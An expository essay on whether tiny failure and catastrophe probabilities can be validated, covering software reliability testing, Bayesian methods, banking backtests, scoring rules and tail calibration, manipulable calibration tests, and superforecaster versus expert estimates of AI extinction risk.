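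### Software that must almost never fail

Engineers faced this problem when computers took over the controls of aircraft and the protection systems of nuclear reactors. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, show why a limit of one catastrophic failure per billion hours is not excessive. At that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years would still have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure, and each aircraft carries many critical systems.

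In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, published the same year, two NASA engineers, Butler and Finelli, calculated how long testing would take. They assumed a requirement of one failure in a billion ten-hour missions. A single unit that just met it would run for an average of 1.14 million years before failing. With 10,000 units tested at once, the average wait for the first failure would still be 114 years.

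They also examined two ways of avoiding the wait. The first is to extrapolate from debugging. Programmers test a program until it fails, fix the fault and repeat, and a "reliability growth model" projects the improvement forward. In one experiment, the failure probability per input fell from 0.98 to below 0.001 as programmers removed six bugs. On the fitted trend, they would have had to remove 23 bugs to meet the requirement. Finding the last one alone would have taken about 340,000 years, because the faults that remain late in debugging are rare and take the longest to appear.

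The second is redundancy. Three teams write separate versions of a program, and the system follows the majority. If each version fails independently once in a million executions, two or more will fail together about three times in a trillion. At one execution per second, that gives a failure probability of about 1 in 100 million per hour. Without independence, the figure could be anywhere from zero to about 1 in 100. Programmers tend to make mistakes on the same difficult inputs. When Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs, they found far more joint failures than independence would predict. Butler and Finelli add that even if joint failures were hundreds of times as frequent as independence implies, a century of testing could easily show none.

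Littlewood and Strigini reach a similar conclusion with Bayesian methods. If an observer starts by treating all failure rates as equally likely, and the software then runs for t₀ hours without failing, the probability that it will run for another t hours is

t₀ / (t₀ + t).

If an observer starts with no favourable view of a piece of software and sees it run for some time without failing, there is a 50:50 chance that it will last as long again. A thousand hours without failure give only about a 0.1% chance of a million more. An observer who starts with a more favourable view can reach a higher probability, but most of it then comes from that starting view. In one example, an observer who sees the software survive a thousand hours ends with even odds that it will survive a million, but she had to give it a 46% chance before the test began.

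A good development process gives only limited support for such a view. Suppose that a company's method has produced ultra-reliable software in all n of its previous projects. If we assume that all success rates for the method were equally likely beforehand, the probability that the next project succeeds is (n + 1)/(n + 2), or 92% after ten successes. That leaves an 8% chance that the software misses its reliability target. Littlewood and Strigini think even this estimate is probably optimistic, because new projects differ from old ones and companies seldom know how reliable their earlier products were.

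Software may still be this reliable, but it is hard to know that before years of use. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), Littlewood and Strigini looked back on their argument and said that the strictest reliability claim engineers can justify depends on the system and on the evidence they can collect. They objected to readers who credited them with a fixed limit, such as 1 failure in 10,000 demands. Simulation now supplies far more trials, though it adds doubts about whether the test equipment would detect a failure. Requirements have meanwhile become stricter. A proposed British reactor needed a protection system that would fail at most once in a billion demands, a hundred times stricter than the requirement for the Sizewell B reactor twenty years earlier.

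### What prior assumptions can buy

Later researchers, several of them from the same centre in London, responded with conservative Bayesian inference. An ordinary Bayesian analysis requires a prior, which assigns a probability to every possible failure rate before testing starts. Few engineers could defend a prior in that much detail. The conservative method requires only the parts they can defend, such as "we are 90% confident that the failure rate is below this level". It then uses the prior that gives the least favourable answer among all those that fit that statement.

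Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, apply the method to self-driving cars. American drivers had about 1.09 fatal events per 100 million miles in 2013. By the rule of three, a car would need 275 million miles without a fatality to show with 95% confidence that it was at least as safe. Now suppose that its makers aimed to be 100 times safer than human drivers, and that before road testing an assessor is 90% confident that they succeeded. The least favourable prior puts that 90% exactly at the makers' goal and the remaining 10% just above the human rate, where an unsafe car is hardest to detect. If the goal is ε and the human rate is p, then n clean miles multiply the odds that the car is safe by about

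e^(n(p − ε)).

The assessor starts at odds of 9 to 1, or 90% confidence, and needs 19 to 1, or 95%. Her odds only have to roughly double, so 69 million miles are enough. If she had started with 10% confidence, she would have needed 476 million. The last column of the table applies the same calculation to a legal limit of 1 in 10,000, with a design goal of 1 in a million.

| Starting point | Clean miles to match human drivers | Clean trials to show a risk below 1 in 10,000 |
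|---|---|---|
| 90% confident that the goal is met | 69 million | 7,500 |
| Rule of three | 275 million | 30,000 |
| 10% confident that the goal is met | 476 million | 52,000 |

So the saving comes from assuming that the car is probably a hundred times safer than the claim requires. Zhao, Salako and colleagues suggest that an assessor could base this assumption on how carefully engineers had verified the car's simpler safety systems, and on the fraction of similar systems, verified in a similar way, that later proved free of dangerous faults. This is sensible, but it runs into the reference class problem again. The assumption also limits what the assessor can claim. It doesn't specify how far below the goal the failure rate might be, so no amount of failure-free driving will justify a claim stricter than the goal.

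Leaving the rest of the prior open can greatly increase the number of observations needed. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako and Muhammad, 2025) considers an assessor who wants to be 99% sure that software will handle its next 46 demands. If she treats all failure probabilities as equally likely, 4,602 demands without a failure are enough. If she fixes only the probabilities of three broad ranges, at values that agree with that same prior, she may need 46,861. The tenfold difference comes from details of the first prior that she might not have been able to defend. Salako and Muhammad accept that for ultra-high reliability even the conservative method needs prior assumptions that strongly influence the result.

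### Trials that come in clusters

All these numbers assume the trials are independent. Suppose 30,000 clean trials were run in 300 batches of 100, and all trials in a batch were bound to turn out the same way because they used the same materials on the same day. The regulator has then seen only 300 independent outcomes, and the rule of three gives a bound of 1 in 100 instead of 1 in 10,000.

Most dependence is weaker than this. Survey statisticians use a formula for the effective sample size, which gives a rough idea of the loss. If n trials come in batches of m, and ρ is the correlation between outcomes in the same batch, then

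effective sample size = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ).

With batches of 100, a correlation of just 0.1 reduces 30,000 trials to about 2,750, and the bound rises to roughly 1 in 900.

Software failures can cluster. One failure may corrupt the program's internal state and make later failures more likely, or several failures may share an outside cause, as when an aircraft flies into a storm and its control system receives one difficult input after another. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) studies what happens when an assessor suspects such clustering. In its model, x is the probability that a given test fails and λ is the probability that a failure is followed by another. If the tests are independent, λ equals x. At the other extreme, λ is 1 and a system that passes its first test passes all of them, so a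 system with a failure probability of 1 in 1,000 has a 99.9% chance of a clean record however many tests the assessor runs.

Suppose the assessor gives a 5% probability to some positive correlation of this kind. As clean tests accumulate, her most cautious justified confidence that the failure probability is below 1 in 10,000 rises at first, then peaks and falls towards zero. This happens because even a very safe system would probably have failed eventually if the tests were independent, so after an extremely long clean run, it becomes a better explanation that the tests were too easy or too alike.

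This is a worst case, and preliminary results suggest that the decline is much less of a problem if the assessor also gives some probability to the software having no faults. A follow-up paper, *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022), finds scenarios in which a clean record supports less confidence than a record with some failures. A few isolated failures show that the tests can detect a fault and that failures don't always come in clusters.

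### Whether survivors can learn from survival

A record of survival can also mislead because only survivors can examine it. *Homo sapiens* has existed for about 200,000 years, so the rule of three would put the natural risk of extinction below about 1 in 67,000 per year. But anyone able to do this calculation would find that their species had survived, even if the risk had been high.

Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom, in *Anthropic Shadow* (2010), argue that this makes survivors underestimate the risk. Suppose that a certain kind of catastrophe had a probability P of happening in the past, and that humanity would have survived it with probability Q. Among the possible histories that still contain people, the share with such a catastrophe in them is

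PQ / (1 − P + PQ).

If P is 50% and Q is 10%, only 9% of surviving histories include a catastrophe. Survivors who used that share to estimate P would get 9% instead of 50%. If nobody could survive the catastrophe, Q is zero and all survivors find no catastrophe in their record, whatever P was. On this view, they can learn nothing about P from that record.

Critics accept the arithmetic but deny that it undermines ordinary inference. The probability of surviving with a clean record is 1 − P, the same probability that someone who had never heard of the anthropic shadow would give to a clean record. The probability of surviving with a catastrophe in the record is PQ. If Q is known and is the same for every candidate value of P, it cancels when one compares those values. The shadow appears only when one divides by the total probability of survival, 1 − P + PQ, which treats survival as a given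 that needs no explanation. But survival is more probable if P is low. In a story by the philosopher John Leslie, fifty marksmen fire at a prisoner and all miss. The prisoner could not have observed his own death, but he still has excellent reason to suspect that they meant to miss.

Defenders can answer that the prisoner existed before the shots, whereas nobody now alive existed 200,000 years ago, when the species' survival was still uncertain. They can add that if the universe contains enough inhabited planets, some will have survivors however high the risk is, so the existence of survivors somewhere is no evidence that the risk is low. Critics can reply that this particular planet was still more likely to survive if the risk was low. Philosophers disagree about the underlying question, which is whether people should reason as though they might not have existed.

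The critics have the better case on more recent dangers. People alive in 1945 could ask whether there would be a nuclear war in their lifetimes, and those still alive are in much the same position as Leslie's prisoner. But they have not learned very much, because some eighty years without a nuclear war only put an upper bound of nearly 4% per year on its probability. The problem of selection by survival does not arise for disasters that leave plenty of witnesses, such as an explosion at a chemical plant.

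### Counting bad days at banks

Banking regulators have made calibration a legal standard for large trading losses, which happen often enough to be counted. A bank that uses its own model to measure trading risk forecasts a daily loss that it should exceed on only 1% of days. Regulators check these forecasts by "backtesting", which the Basel Committee's *Supervisory framework for the use of "backtesting"* (1996) made part of the international rules. Bahrain's version, *CA-9.6 Backtesting*, counts the "exceptions" over 250 business days, meaning the days when the loss was larger than forecast.

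A perfectly calibrated model should have 2.5 exceptions on average. Under the current rules of the Bank for International Settlements, up to four exceptions put the bank in the green zone, five to nine in the amber zone, and ten or more in the red. The bank's required capital depends on a multiplier that rises from 1.50 in the green zone to 2.00 in the red.

The regulators chose these boundaries using the binomial distribution, which gives the probability of each number of exceptions if the days are independent. The table compares a calibrated model with one whose forecasts are too low, so losses exceed them on 2% of days.

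| Zone | Exceptions in 250 days | True rate 1% | True rate 2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Green | 0–4 | 89% | 44% |
| Amber | 5–9 | 11% | 53% |
| Red | 10 or more | less than 0.1% | 3% |

A model that understates the frequency of large losses by half thus has a 44% chance of landing in the best zone. Stricter boundaries would catch more bad models but also penalise more good ones. SAMA's *Statistical considerations in defining the backtesting zones*, the Saudi central bank's version of the rules, acknowledges that either an accurate or an inaccurate model could produce an amber result, and encourages the bank to present more information before anyone acts. The test is also weaker in real markets than the table implies, because bad days tend to cluster in a crisis.

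Backtesting works as well as it does because the forecast concerns a fairly common event. Suppose a bank instead had to forecast the loss it would exceed on only 1 trading day in 10,000, or about once in 40 years. Over 250 days, a calibrated model would have a 97.5% chance of no exceptions. A model that understated the frequency by half would have a 95% chance, and one that understated it by a factor of ten would still have a 78% chance. Most banks would therefore pass even with a poor model. Under the rule of three, showing that the true rate was no more than 1 in 10,000 would take 30,000 trading days without an exception, or 120 years. Few banks would still be using the same model or making the same trades by then.

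## What forecasting scores and calibration tests miss

A forecaster with no record on catastrophes may still have made thousands of forecasts on ordinary questions, and a regulator could average her scores on them. The average would reveal little about how well she estimates very small probabilities, because even a huge relative error in those estimates hardly changes it.

Suppose a forecaster says 1% for an event whose true probability is 1 in 10,000. Her estimate is 100 times too high, but her expected extra penalty under the Brier score is the squared difference between the two numbers, (0.01 − 0.0001)² = 0.000098. This is about the same as the penalty for saying 51% for a fair coin. The opposite mistake, saying 1 in 10,000 when the true probability is 1%, carries the same expected penalty, although it is the one that could let a dangerous project go ahead.

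Under the logarithmic score, the overestimate has an expected penalty of 0.0095 and the underestimate 0.036. A forecaster who gives zero probability to something that then happens receives an infinite penalty. Narayanan and Kapoor, in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, argue that a forecaster who is unsure should therefore report the higher end of her range. But they grant in a footnote that under a proper scoring rule, she gets her best expected score by reporting the mean of the range. If she finds 1% and one in a million equally plausible, the mean is about 0.5%. That is fairly near the top of her range, but she isn't exaggerating by reporting it, because it is her credence in the event.

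### Telling two forecasters apart

Narayanan and Kapoor also imagine two forecasters, F and G, who know the true probability of every event they are asked about. These probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. F always reports the true probability. G does too, except that she never goes below 1%, so she gives 1% to an event whose true probability is one in a million. They calculate that for F to have a 95% chance of the better average score, each forecaster would have to make about a hundred million forecasts under the logarithmic score, or about a trillion under the Brier score. They conclude that systematic overestimation of tail risks, the risks of rare and extreme outcomes, is "empirically undetectable".

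To see where these numbers come from, write ε for G's floor of 0.01. The two forecasters differ only when the true probability p is below ε, which is the case for 1% of questions. On such a question, G's expected extra Brier penalty is (ε − p)². Averaged over all questions, F's advantage is

∫₀^ε (ε − p)² dp = ε³/3,

or about 0.00000033 per question. Under the logarithmic score it is about ε²/4, or 0.000025. Luck has a much larger effect on both scores. Narayanan and Kapoor put the variance of a single score at about 0.1, so an average over N questions has a standard deviation of about √(0.1/N). That becomes smaller than F's advantage only when N is of the order of 1/ε⁴ for the logarithmic score and 1/ε⁶ for the Brier score. They leave out constant factors. With those included, the totals are about two billion and two trillion.

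The totals are this large because F and G answer different questions. Nearly all the luck in their scores comes from questions with probabilities above 1%, where the two would have given identical forecasts. If they answered the same questions, that luck would cancel when their scores were compared. Narayanan and Kapoor do not work out this case.

Let D be G's penalty minus F's on one question. It is zero whenever p is at least ε. Below that, under the Brier score, D is ε² − p² if the event does not happen and −(ε − p)(2 − ε − p) if it does. These two values are 2(ε − p) apart, so the variance of D is 4(ε − p)²p(1 − p), which averages about ε⁴/3 over all questions. For a 95% chance that F comes out ahead, his expected advantage must be 1.645 times its standard error:

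N ≈ 1.645² × (ε⁴/3) / (ε³/3)² = 8.1/ε² ≈ 81,000.

Under the logarithmic score, the variance and the average advantage are both about ε²/4, so

N ≈ 1.645² × (ε²/4) / (ε²/4)² = 10.8/ε² ≈ 108,000.

Both results use a bell curve to approximate the total, which is rough because on average only four or five of the events below 1% will happen. A more exact calculation gives about 100,000 for the Brier score and 140,000 for the logarithmic score.

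| Score | F's average advantage per question | Different questions | Same questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logarithmic | 0.000025 | hundreds of millions or more | roughly 100,000 |
| Brier | 0.00000033 | a trillion or more | roughly 100,000 |

F and G disagree only on questions with a true probability below 1%, which are about 1,000 of the 100,000 they share, so a regulator could ignore the rest. Choe and Ramdas (2021), in *Comparing Sequential Forecasters*, provide a method for such comparisons, which they tried on baseball and weather forecasts. It gives a range for the average difference in score between two forecasters of the same events, and the range is narrower when the differences vary less. The regulator can check this range after every outcome and stop at any time.

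Larger errors take fewer forecasts to detect. If G gives a 1% chance to each of 300 independent events, and each actually has a one-in-a-million chance, almost certainly none will happen. By the rule of three, zero events in 300 is just enough to reject her 1%.

So a regulator can detect this kind of overestimation where many comparable questions have known answers. A lower floor requires more questions. For a floor of 1 in 10,000, the same formulas give about a billion shared questions, about 100,000 of them below the floor. Nobody has 100,000 settled questions about whether new technologies will cause catastrophes. Narayanan and Kapoor are right that a track record can't validate an estimate of extinction risk, but the main obstacle, which they also discuss, is the lack of comparable questions, and a better scoring rule would not supply them.

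### Judging only the disasters

Scoring only the cases in which disaster struck stops ordinary questions from swamping the rare ones in an average, but a forecaster who knows she will be scored this way does best by always predicting disaster. *Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, 2015) gives this problem its name and cites the L'Aquila earthquake of 2009, which killed 309 people, as an example. In 2012 an Italian court convicted six scientists and an official of manslaughter for failing to warn the public. The Supreme Court cleared the scientists in 2015, but the case gave their colleagues a reason to issue warnings too often.

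Lerch and colleagues used a simulation to show how badly this kind of judging can mislead. They drew 10,000 values of a quantity with a long-run average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. One forecaster knew everything that could help predict each value. Another always forecast 0. A third, the "extremist", knew as much as the first but deliberately added 2.5 to every forecast.

| Forecaster | Mean squared error, all cases | Mean squared error, largest 5% |
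|---|---|---|
| Fully informed | 0.67 | 2.12 |
| Always 0 | 0.99 | 4.30 |
| Extremist | 6.96 | 1.61 |

The extremist is by far the worst forecaster overall but scores best when only the extreme cases are counted. *Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* (2023) shows that sorting forecasts by outcome is enough to bias the comparison. Sorting them by what the forecaster predicted, as a calibration table does, avoids the problem. Another solution is to choose a high threshold in advance and give extra weight to how well each forecast handles values above it, whether or not an extreme event follows. *Weighted verification tools to evaluate univariate and multivariate forecasts for high-impact weather* (Allen, Bhend and colleagues, 2022) describes several scores of this type that remain proper.

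The dilemma arose recently in a dispute about AI weather models. Zhang and colleagues concluded in 2026 that physics-based models were better than AI models at forecasting record heat. Wessel, Spuler and colleagues disagree in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat* (2026). The earlier comparison used a single run of a physics model and AI forecasts that estimate the average of the possible outcomes. An average is bound to look too cool on a day that breaks a record. A single run is often hotter than the average, so it does well when only those days are scored. When Wessel and colleagues compared full probability forecasts on every day of 2022, two AI models beat the physics model, with Brier scores for record heat three days ahead that were 21% and 24% better.

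### Calibration in the tail

Weighted scores don't fully solve the problem of extremes. For any proper scoring rule, some forecast is badly wrong about the tail yet has an expected score arbitrarily close to the true distribution's. *Tail calibration of probabilistic forecasts* (Allen, Koh and colleagues, 2025) proves that combining several scores doesn't help, and proposes checking calibration in the tail directly.

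Their method applies to forecasts that give a whole probability distribution for a quantity, such as tomorrow's rainfall. The tester picks a high threshold t, say 10 mm, and checks two conditions. One concerns occurrence, or how often rainfall exceeds the threshold:

occurrence ratio = (number of days above t) / (sum of the forecast probabilities of exceeding t)

The ratio of observed to expected days should be close to 1. If the forecasts imply 100 such days and 150 occur, the ratio is 1.5 and the forecasts were too low.

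The other condition concerns severity, or how far the rainfall exceeds the threshold. Suppose the threshold is 10 mm, a forecast gives a 4% chance of more than 10 mm and a 1% chance of more than 20 mm, and 20 mm falls. Three quarters of the 4% was for amounts between 10 and 20 mm, so the day gets a value of 0.75. If the severity forecasts are right, these values will be spread evenly between 0 and 1 across all the days above the threshold. Values clustered near 1 mean that the extremes were more severe than forecast.

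A forecaster can meet either condition while failing the other. If she doubles the probability of every amount above the threshold, her severity forecasts are still right, but her occurrence ratio is 0.5. Allen and colleagues therefore plot both together. For each u between 0 and 1, they count the days above the threshold with a severity value of at most u, and divide that count by the sum of the forecast probabilities of exceeding the threshold. Good forecasts produce a line close to the diagonal, and its height at u = 1 is the occurrence ratio. They redraw the line for higher and higher thresholds, and the forecasts are tail calibrated if it approaches the diagonal.

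One study tested calibration on 81,548 one-day rainfall forecasts for 112 weather stations in central Europe, with thresholds of 5, 10 and 15 mm. The raw forecasts came from 51 runs of a physics model and were almost useless for the most extreme amounts, because they gave zero probability to any amount above the highest run. Two statistical corrections, one using a logistic distribution and the other a distribution from extreme value theory, made the forecasts far better calibrated overall. The logistic version scored about 1% better on average, so a meteorologist relying on the usual checks would probably have chosen it. But it badly underestimated heavy rain, and only the extreme-value version was reasonably calibrated in the tail.

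Even that version had mixed results on formal tests. It clearly failed the severity test at 5 mm but passed at 15 mm, where its occurrence result was borderline. The tests also assume independent cases, which is doubtful when one storm can drench many stations. And 15 mm is not very extreme, since rainfall exceeds it on roughly 1 day in 200. That leaves about 400 cases to study, compared with about eight for a threshold exceeded on 1 day in 10,000.

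In the heat study, Wessel and colleagues found an occurrence ratio of 1.48 for the physics model's forecasts of records, meaning that records happened about one and a half times as often as forecast. A standard statistical correction lowered the ratio to 0.72, so the corrected forecasts gave too many warnings. But they missed about as few records as the AI models did, so someone who looked only at the records that occurred would have thought they were as good as the AI models' forecasts.

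Researchers have started to train models to meet both conditions, as in *Enforcing tail calibration when training probabilistic forecast models* (2025), but neither the training nor the test applies directly to a yes-or-no catastrophe. Rainfall has a scale, so a tester can start with fairly heavy rain, which is common enough to count, and then raise the threshold. If the only outcomes are catastrophe and no catastrophe, there is no threshold to raise and no severity to check. The occurrence ratio then only compares the number of catastrophes with the forecasts, and for an unprecedented event that number is zero. The method could work for hazards with a natural scale, such as floods or radiation leaks, if the forecaster gives probabilities for the whole scale and enough moderately bad events have occurred.

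### Passing without knowledge

So far, every forecaster except the extremist has reported what they believe. A developer whose project depends on passing a calibration test has an incentive to report something else. One of the three conclusions the philosopher Teddy Seidenfeld drew about calibration in 1985 is about this incentive.

He argued that a survey of people's calibration is useless unless one considers how its questions are connected. If fifty questions all depend on whether the same war breaks out, the answers amount to little more than one observation. He also thought that long-run calibration was no reason to prefer one coherent forecaster to another, since they all expect to achieve it, as in Dawid's theorem. In the short run, he argued, scoring people on calibration encourages them to hedge, because a forecaster can score better by ignoring what she knows about the case at hand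 and quoting the frequency in some larger, more predictable group.

Hartline, Hu and Wu (2025), in *A Perfectly Truthful Calibration Measure*, give an example of hedging in which a doctor knows each patient's exact risk of a disease. The risks are all different and lie between 1/3 and 2/3. If she reports them, each forecast is used only once, so the observed frequency for each is either 0 or 1, and her expected calibration error is at least 1/3. If she says 50% for everybody, her error shrinks towards zero as the number of patients grows. They also found that replacing a set of forecasts with its average never increases the error under any calibration measure known before their own, whatever the outcomes. By these measures, a developer who knows in detail which projects are dangerous would score at least as well by giving every project the average risk.

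*Asymptotic Calibration* (Foster and Vohra, 1998) proves that a forecaster who knows nothing about the events can become calibrated, provided that she can randomise. *Calibration* (Foster and Vohra, 2011) gives a short proof of a slightly weaker version by treating forecasting as a game against an opponent called Nature. Nature chooses a sequence of wet and dry days, and the forecaster chooses a rule that turns past weather into forecasts. She can forecast only 0, 1/k, 2/k and so on up to 1, and she loses an amount equal to her calibration error.

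Suppose the forecaster knew Nature's strategy in advance, though the strategy could still involve chance. She could then work out the probability of rain each day and round it to the nearest forecast she is allowed to give. Over enough days, the frequency of rain on days with a given forecast would be close to that forecast, and her expected error would be at most about 1/k, whatever Nature's strategy was.

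The rest follows from the minimax theorem, which applies to finite games in which one player's gain is the other's loss. If both players can randomise, the value of such a game is the same whichever player commits first. The forecaster can keep her expected error below 1/k when Nature commits first, so she also has a randomised rule that does so when she commits first and Nature replies with the worst possible sequence. This rule works for any weather, even if the forecaster knows no meteorology.

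When catastrophes are rare, someone who is only pretending to estimate the risk can say 1 in 10,000 for every project and look calibrated until something goes wrong.

### Harder tests

By Sandroni's theorem, an uninformed forecaster can pass any test that reaches a verdict after a fixed number of forecasts and almost never fails a fully informed forecaster. A regulator can't prevent this by keeping the test secret because, as Foster and Vohra point out, the uninformed forecaster can treat a secret test as a random mixture of known ones.

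Olszewski and Sandroni (2008), in *Manipulability of Future-Independent Tests*, showed that a stronger test has to use what a forecaster would predict given data nobody has seen yet. For example, she might have to state what she would predict next month if this month were dry and if it were wet. A forecaster who publishes only tomorrow's chance of rain doesn't supply this information. In *A nonmanipulable test* (2009), they constructed a test that a pretender cannot be sure of passing. The practical value of such tests is uncertain, because in one version a pretender may take an extremely long time to fail.

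Another approach limits how much computing an ignorant forecaster can do. Fortnow and Vohra designed a simple test that such a forecaster could pass only by factoring large numbers, which no publicly known method does efficiently on ordinary computers. Their result suggests being suspicious of any forecaster who needs a method vastly more complicated than the test.

Testing several forecasters together is more practical. Feinberg and Stewart's "cross-calibration" test groups days by the combination of forecasts made and checks each forecaster separately within each group. As in the method of Roth and colleagues, forecasters who disagree about the same days can't all match the outcomes. A pretender who doesn't know what the expert will say cannot be sure of passing. This protection depends on at least one forecaster being an expert, and a panel assessing an unprecedented technology could easily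 have none. Olszewski and Sandroni showed that if no forecaster knows the truth, they can all pass a comparative test with false forecasts, without coordinating.

### Making honesty pay

Since 2024, researchers have also tried to remove the incentive to misreport. *Truthfulness of Calibration Measures* (Haghtalab, Qiao and colleagues, 2024) defines a measure as truthful if a forecaster who knows the true probabilities can expect close to the lowest possible penalty by reporting them. Proper scoring rules are truthful, but they penalize even a perfectly calibrated forecaster, who gets a Brier score of 0.25 on fair coin tosses, however many there are. The standard calibration measures the paper examined were all far from truthful.

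*Truthful Calibration Measures for Sequential Prediction* (Gokul, Hartline and colleagues, 2026) explains the problem with an example, to which numbers have been added here. Suppose the chance of rain is 50% for 100 days, then 0% for 100 days, then 100% for 100 days. An honest forecaster who knows this reports those probabilities. If it rains on 54 of the first 100 days, her expected calibration error is (100/300) × 0.04, or about 0.013. A dishonest forecaster sees the same 54 wet days, then says 50% on eight days that she knows will be dry. She has then said 50% on 108 days, 54 of them wet, so her measured error is exactly zero.

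Haghtalab and colleagues make this trick much less useful by scoring only a random selection of the days. The forecaster no longer knows which of her earlier errors she needs to offset, so lying can reduce her expected penalty by at most a constant factor.

When all the forecasts come before any of the outcomes, exact truthfulness is possible. Hartline and colleagues achieve it by picking a random cut-off between 0 and 1 and dividing the forecasts into those below it and those above. In each group they take the difference between the sum of the forecasts and the number of events, and square it. They add the two results, divide by the square of the number of forecasts, and average over all possible cut-offs. With T forecasts and true probabilities p₁ to p_T, the expected result is

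(error measured against the true probabilities) + (1/T²) × Σ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ).

The forecaster can't affect the last term, and the error is zero if she reports the true probabilities, so honesty is her best policy.

When outcomes arrive one at a time, no measure that reliably distinguishes calibrated forecasts from miscalibrated ones can always make honesty the best strategy. Gokul and colleagues prove this by considering very unlucky sequences. If a fair coin lands tails on each of the first n tosses, an honest forecaster has given heads a 50% chance n times without it coming up once. If she knows that the next n tosses will all be heads, she can repair her record by dishonestly continuing to say 50%. But the chance of n tails in a row is only 1 in 2ⁿ. They also construct a measure for which the benefit of lying becomes negligible as the number of forecasts grows.

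These measures could make routine forecasting more honest, but they would do little to make a single catastrophe estimate honest. For one forecast, Hartline and colleagues' measure is the squared error, so the earlier calculation applies. A developer that believes the risk is 1 in 100 but reports just under 1 in 10,000 raises its expected penalty by about 0.000098. If approval requires a report below 1 in 10,000, the developer will gain by lying unless each point of penalty costs it more than 10,000 times what the approval is worth.

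### What a pass is worth

Failing a calibration test is therefore more informative than passing one. Suppose that a third of the people who apply to assess risks are real experts, a third are skilled pretenders, and a third are honest but poorly informed, and that their chances of passing are 95%, 95% and 20% respectively. Someone who fails has less than a 6% chance of being an expert. Someone who passes has a 45% chance of being an expert and the same chance of being a pretender, because the test removes most of the honest but poorly informed applicants but does not distinguish experts from pretenders.

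A regulator can make a calibration test more reliable by choosing the questions herself and giving the same ones to rival forecasters who don't know each other's answers. She should also check resolution, include as many unlikely events as possible, and note the smallest probability for which she had enough cases to detect an error. If that probability was 1%, a pass is evidence about how the forecaster handles risks of about 1%. A developer who cites it to support an estimate of 1 in 10,000 still has to justify extrapolating to a probability 100 times smaller.

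## How human forecasters do on unlikely events

The Forecasting Research Institute has asked superforecasters, people with excellent forecasting records, to make this kind of extrapolation. In its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, from June to October 2022, 89 superforecasters and 80 experts on subjects such as AI, nuclear weapons and pandemics estimated the probability of human extinction. The institute wanted to know whether the two groups could persuade each other, and whether people who were accurate about the near future agreed about the distant future.

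### The tournament and its estimates

Ezra Karger, the institute's research director, described the design in an interview with Rodriguez and Harris (2024), *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*. Participants first made forecasts in private. They then revised them in teams of only superforecasters or only experts, and later in mixed teams. Finally, each team saw the other teams' forecasts. Participants explained their reasoning throughout, and their teammates voted on which explanations deserved cash prizes. The institute also set aside money to reward accuracy on questions that would resolve by 2024 or 2030. For long-run questions, a reward payable in 2100 would motivate nobody, so participants gave their own estimates without a reward and earned money by predicting other participants' answers.

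The tournament counted a fall in the world's population to below 5,000 as extinction. Rose Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute, reports these median estimates:

| AI causes extinction by | Superforecasters | AI experts | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.0001% | 0.02% | 200 |
| 2050 | 0.03% | 1.1% | 37 |
| 2100 | 0.38% | 3% | 8 |

The superforecasters' median estimate of the risk by 2030 is 1 in a million, and the experts' is 1 in 5,000. If the law limited that risk to 1 in 10,000, the regulator's choice between the two groups would determine whether the estimated risk exceeded the limit.

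Both groups put the chance of extinction by 2100 from natural causes such as asteroids, for which there is a long geological record, at about 0.004%, so the experts did not simply exaggerate every small risk. But the experts were volunteers and may not have been typical of their fields. Commenters on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* noted that 42% of the experts had attended a meetup of effective altruists, a movement that takes extinction risk very seriously, compared with 9% of superforecasters. About half of the experts also dropped out, compared with a fifth of the superforecasters.

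Four months of argument changed few minds. The superforecasters' median probability of human extinction from AI by 2100 fell from 0.5% to 0.38%, and the AI experts' median fell from 6% to 3%. Karger puts little weight on this modest convergence, because news about AI safety during the tournament could also have reassured the experts. In *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (2025), Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues suggest that participants looked for evidence that confirmed their views, and did so more freely when they were unlikely to be proved wrong soon. The people most worried about AI made extreme forecasts only about the distant future.

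### Accuracy on the first 38 questions

By mid-2025, the Forecasting Research Institute knew the answers to 38 of the tournament's 172 questions. Both groups had underestimated progress in AI, the superforecasters by more. The table shows the average probability each group gave to what happened, as reported in the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
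|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Both groups were too optimistic about climate technology. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes in 2024. The superforecasters' median forecast was 0.32 million tonnes, and the experts' was 0.60 million.

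Across all 38 questions, the most and least accurate groups in the tournament differed in accuracy by only 0.18 standard deviations, which was not statistically significant. Both did far better than a sample of educated members of the public. But individual participants failed to beat two simple rules, one predicting no change and the other extending the current trend. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, but the median still did not clearly beat the trend rule. The simple rules did well partly because many questions asked about unlikely events that did not happen. Such questions do little to distinguish a forecaster who says 1% from one who says 0.01%.

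The institute then compared participants' short-run accuracy with their estimates of long-run risk. All the correlations were close to zero and none was significant. Short-run scores therefore give little basis for choosing between the two groups, but this result is only weak evidence that forecasting skill fails to carry over to long-run questions.

One reason is that 38 questions measure skill poorly, especially when several depend on the same trend in AI. Luck in the scores weakens their correlation with anything else. If only a quarter of the variation in accuracy reflected skill, a true correlation of 0.3 would appear on average as 0.3 × √0.25 = 0.15. With 169 people, a correlation must be about 0.15 to be statistically significant, so this one would fall short about half the time. The narrow gap between the groups makes the problem worse because it leaves little difference in accuracy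 to correlate with anything.

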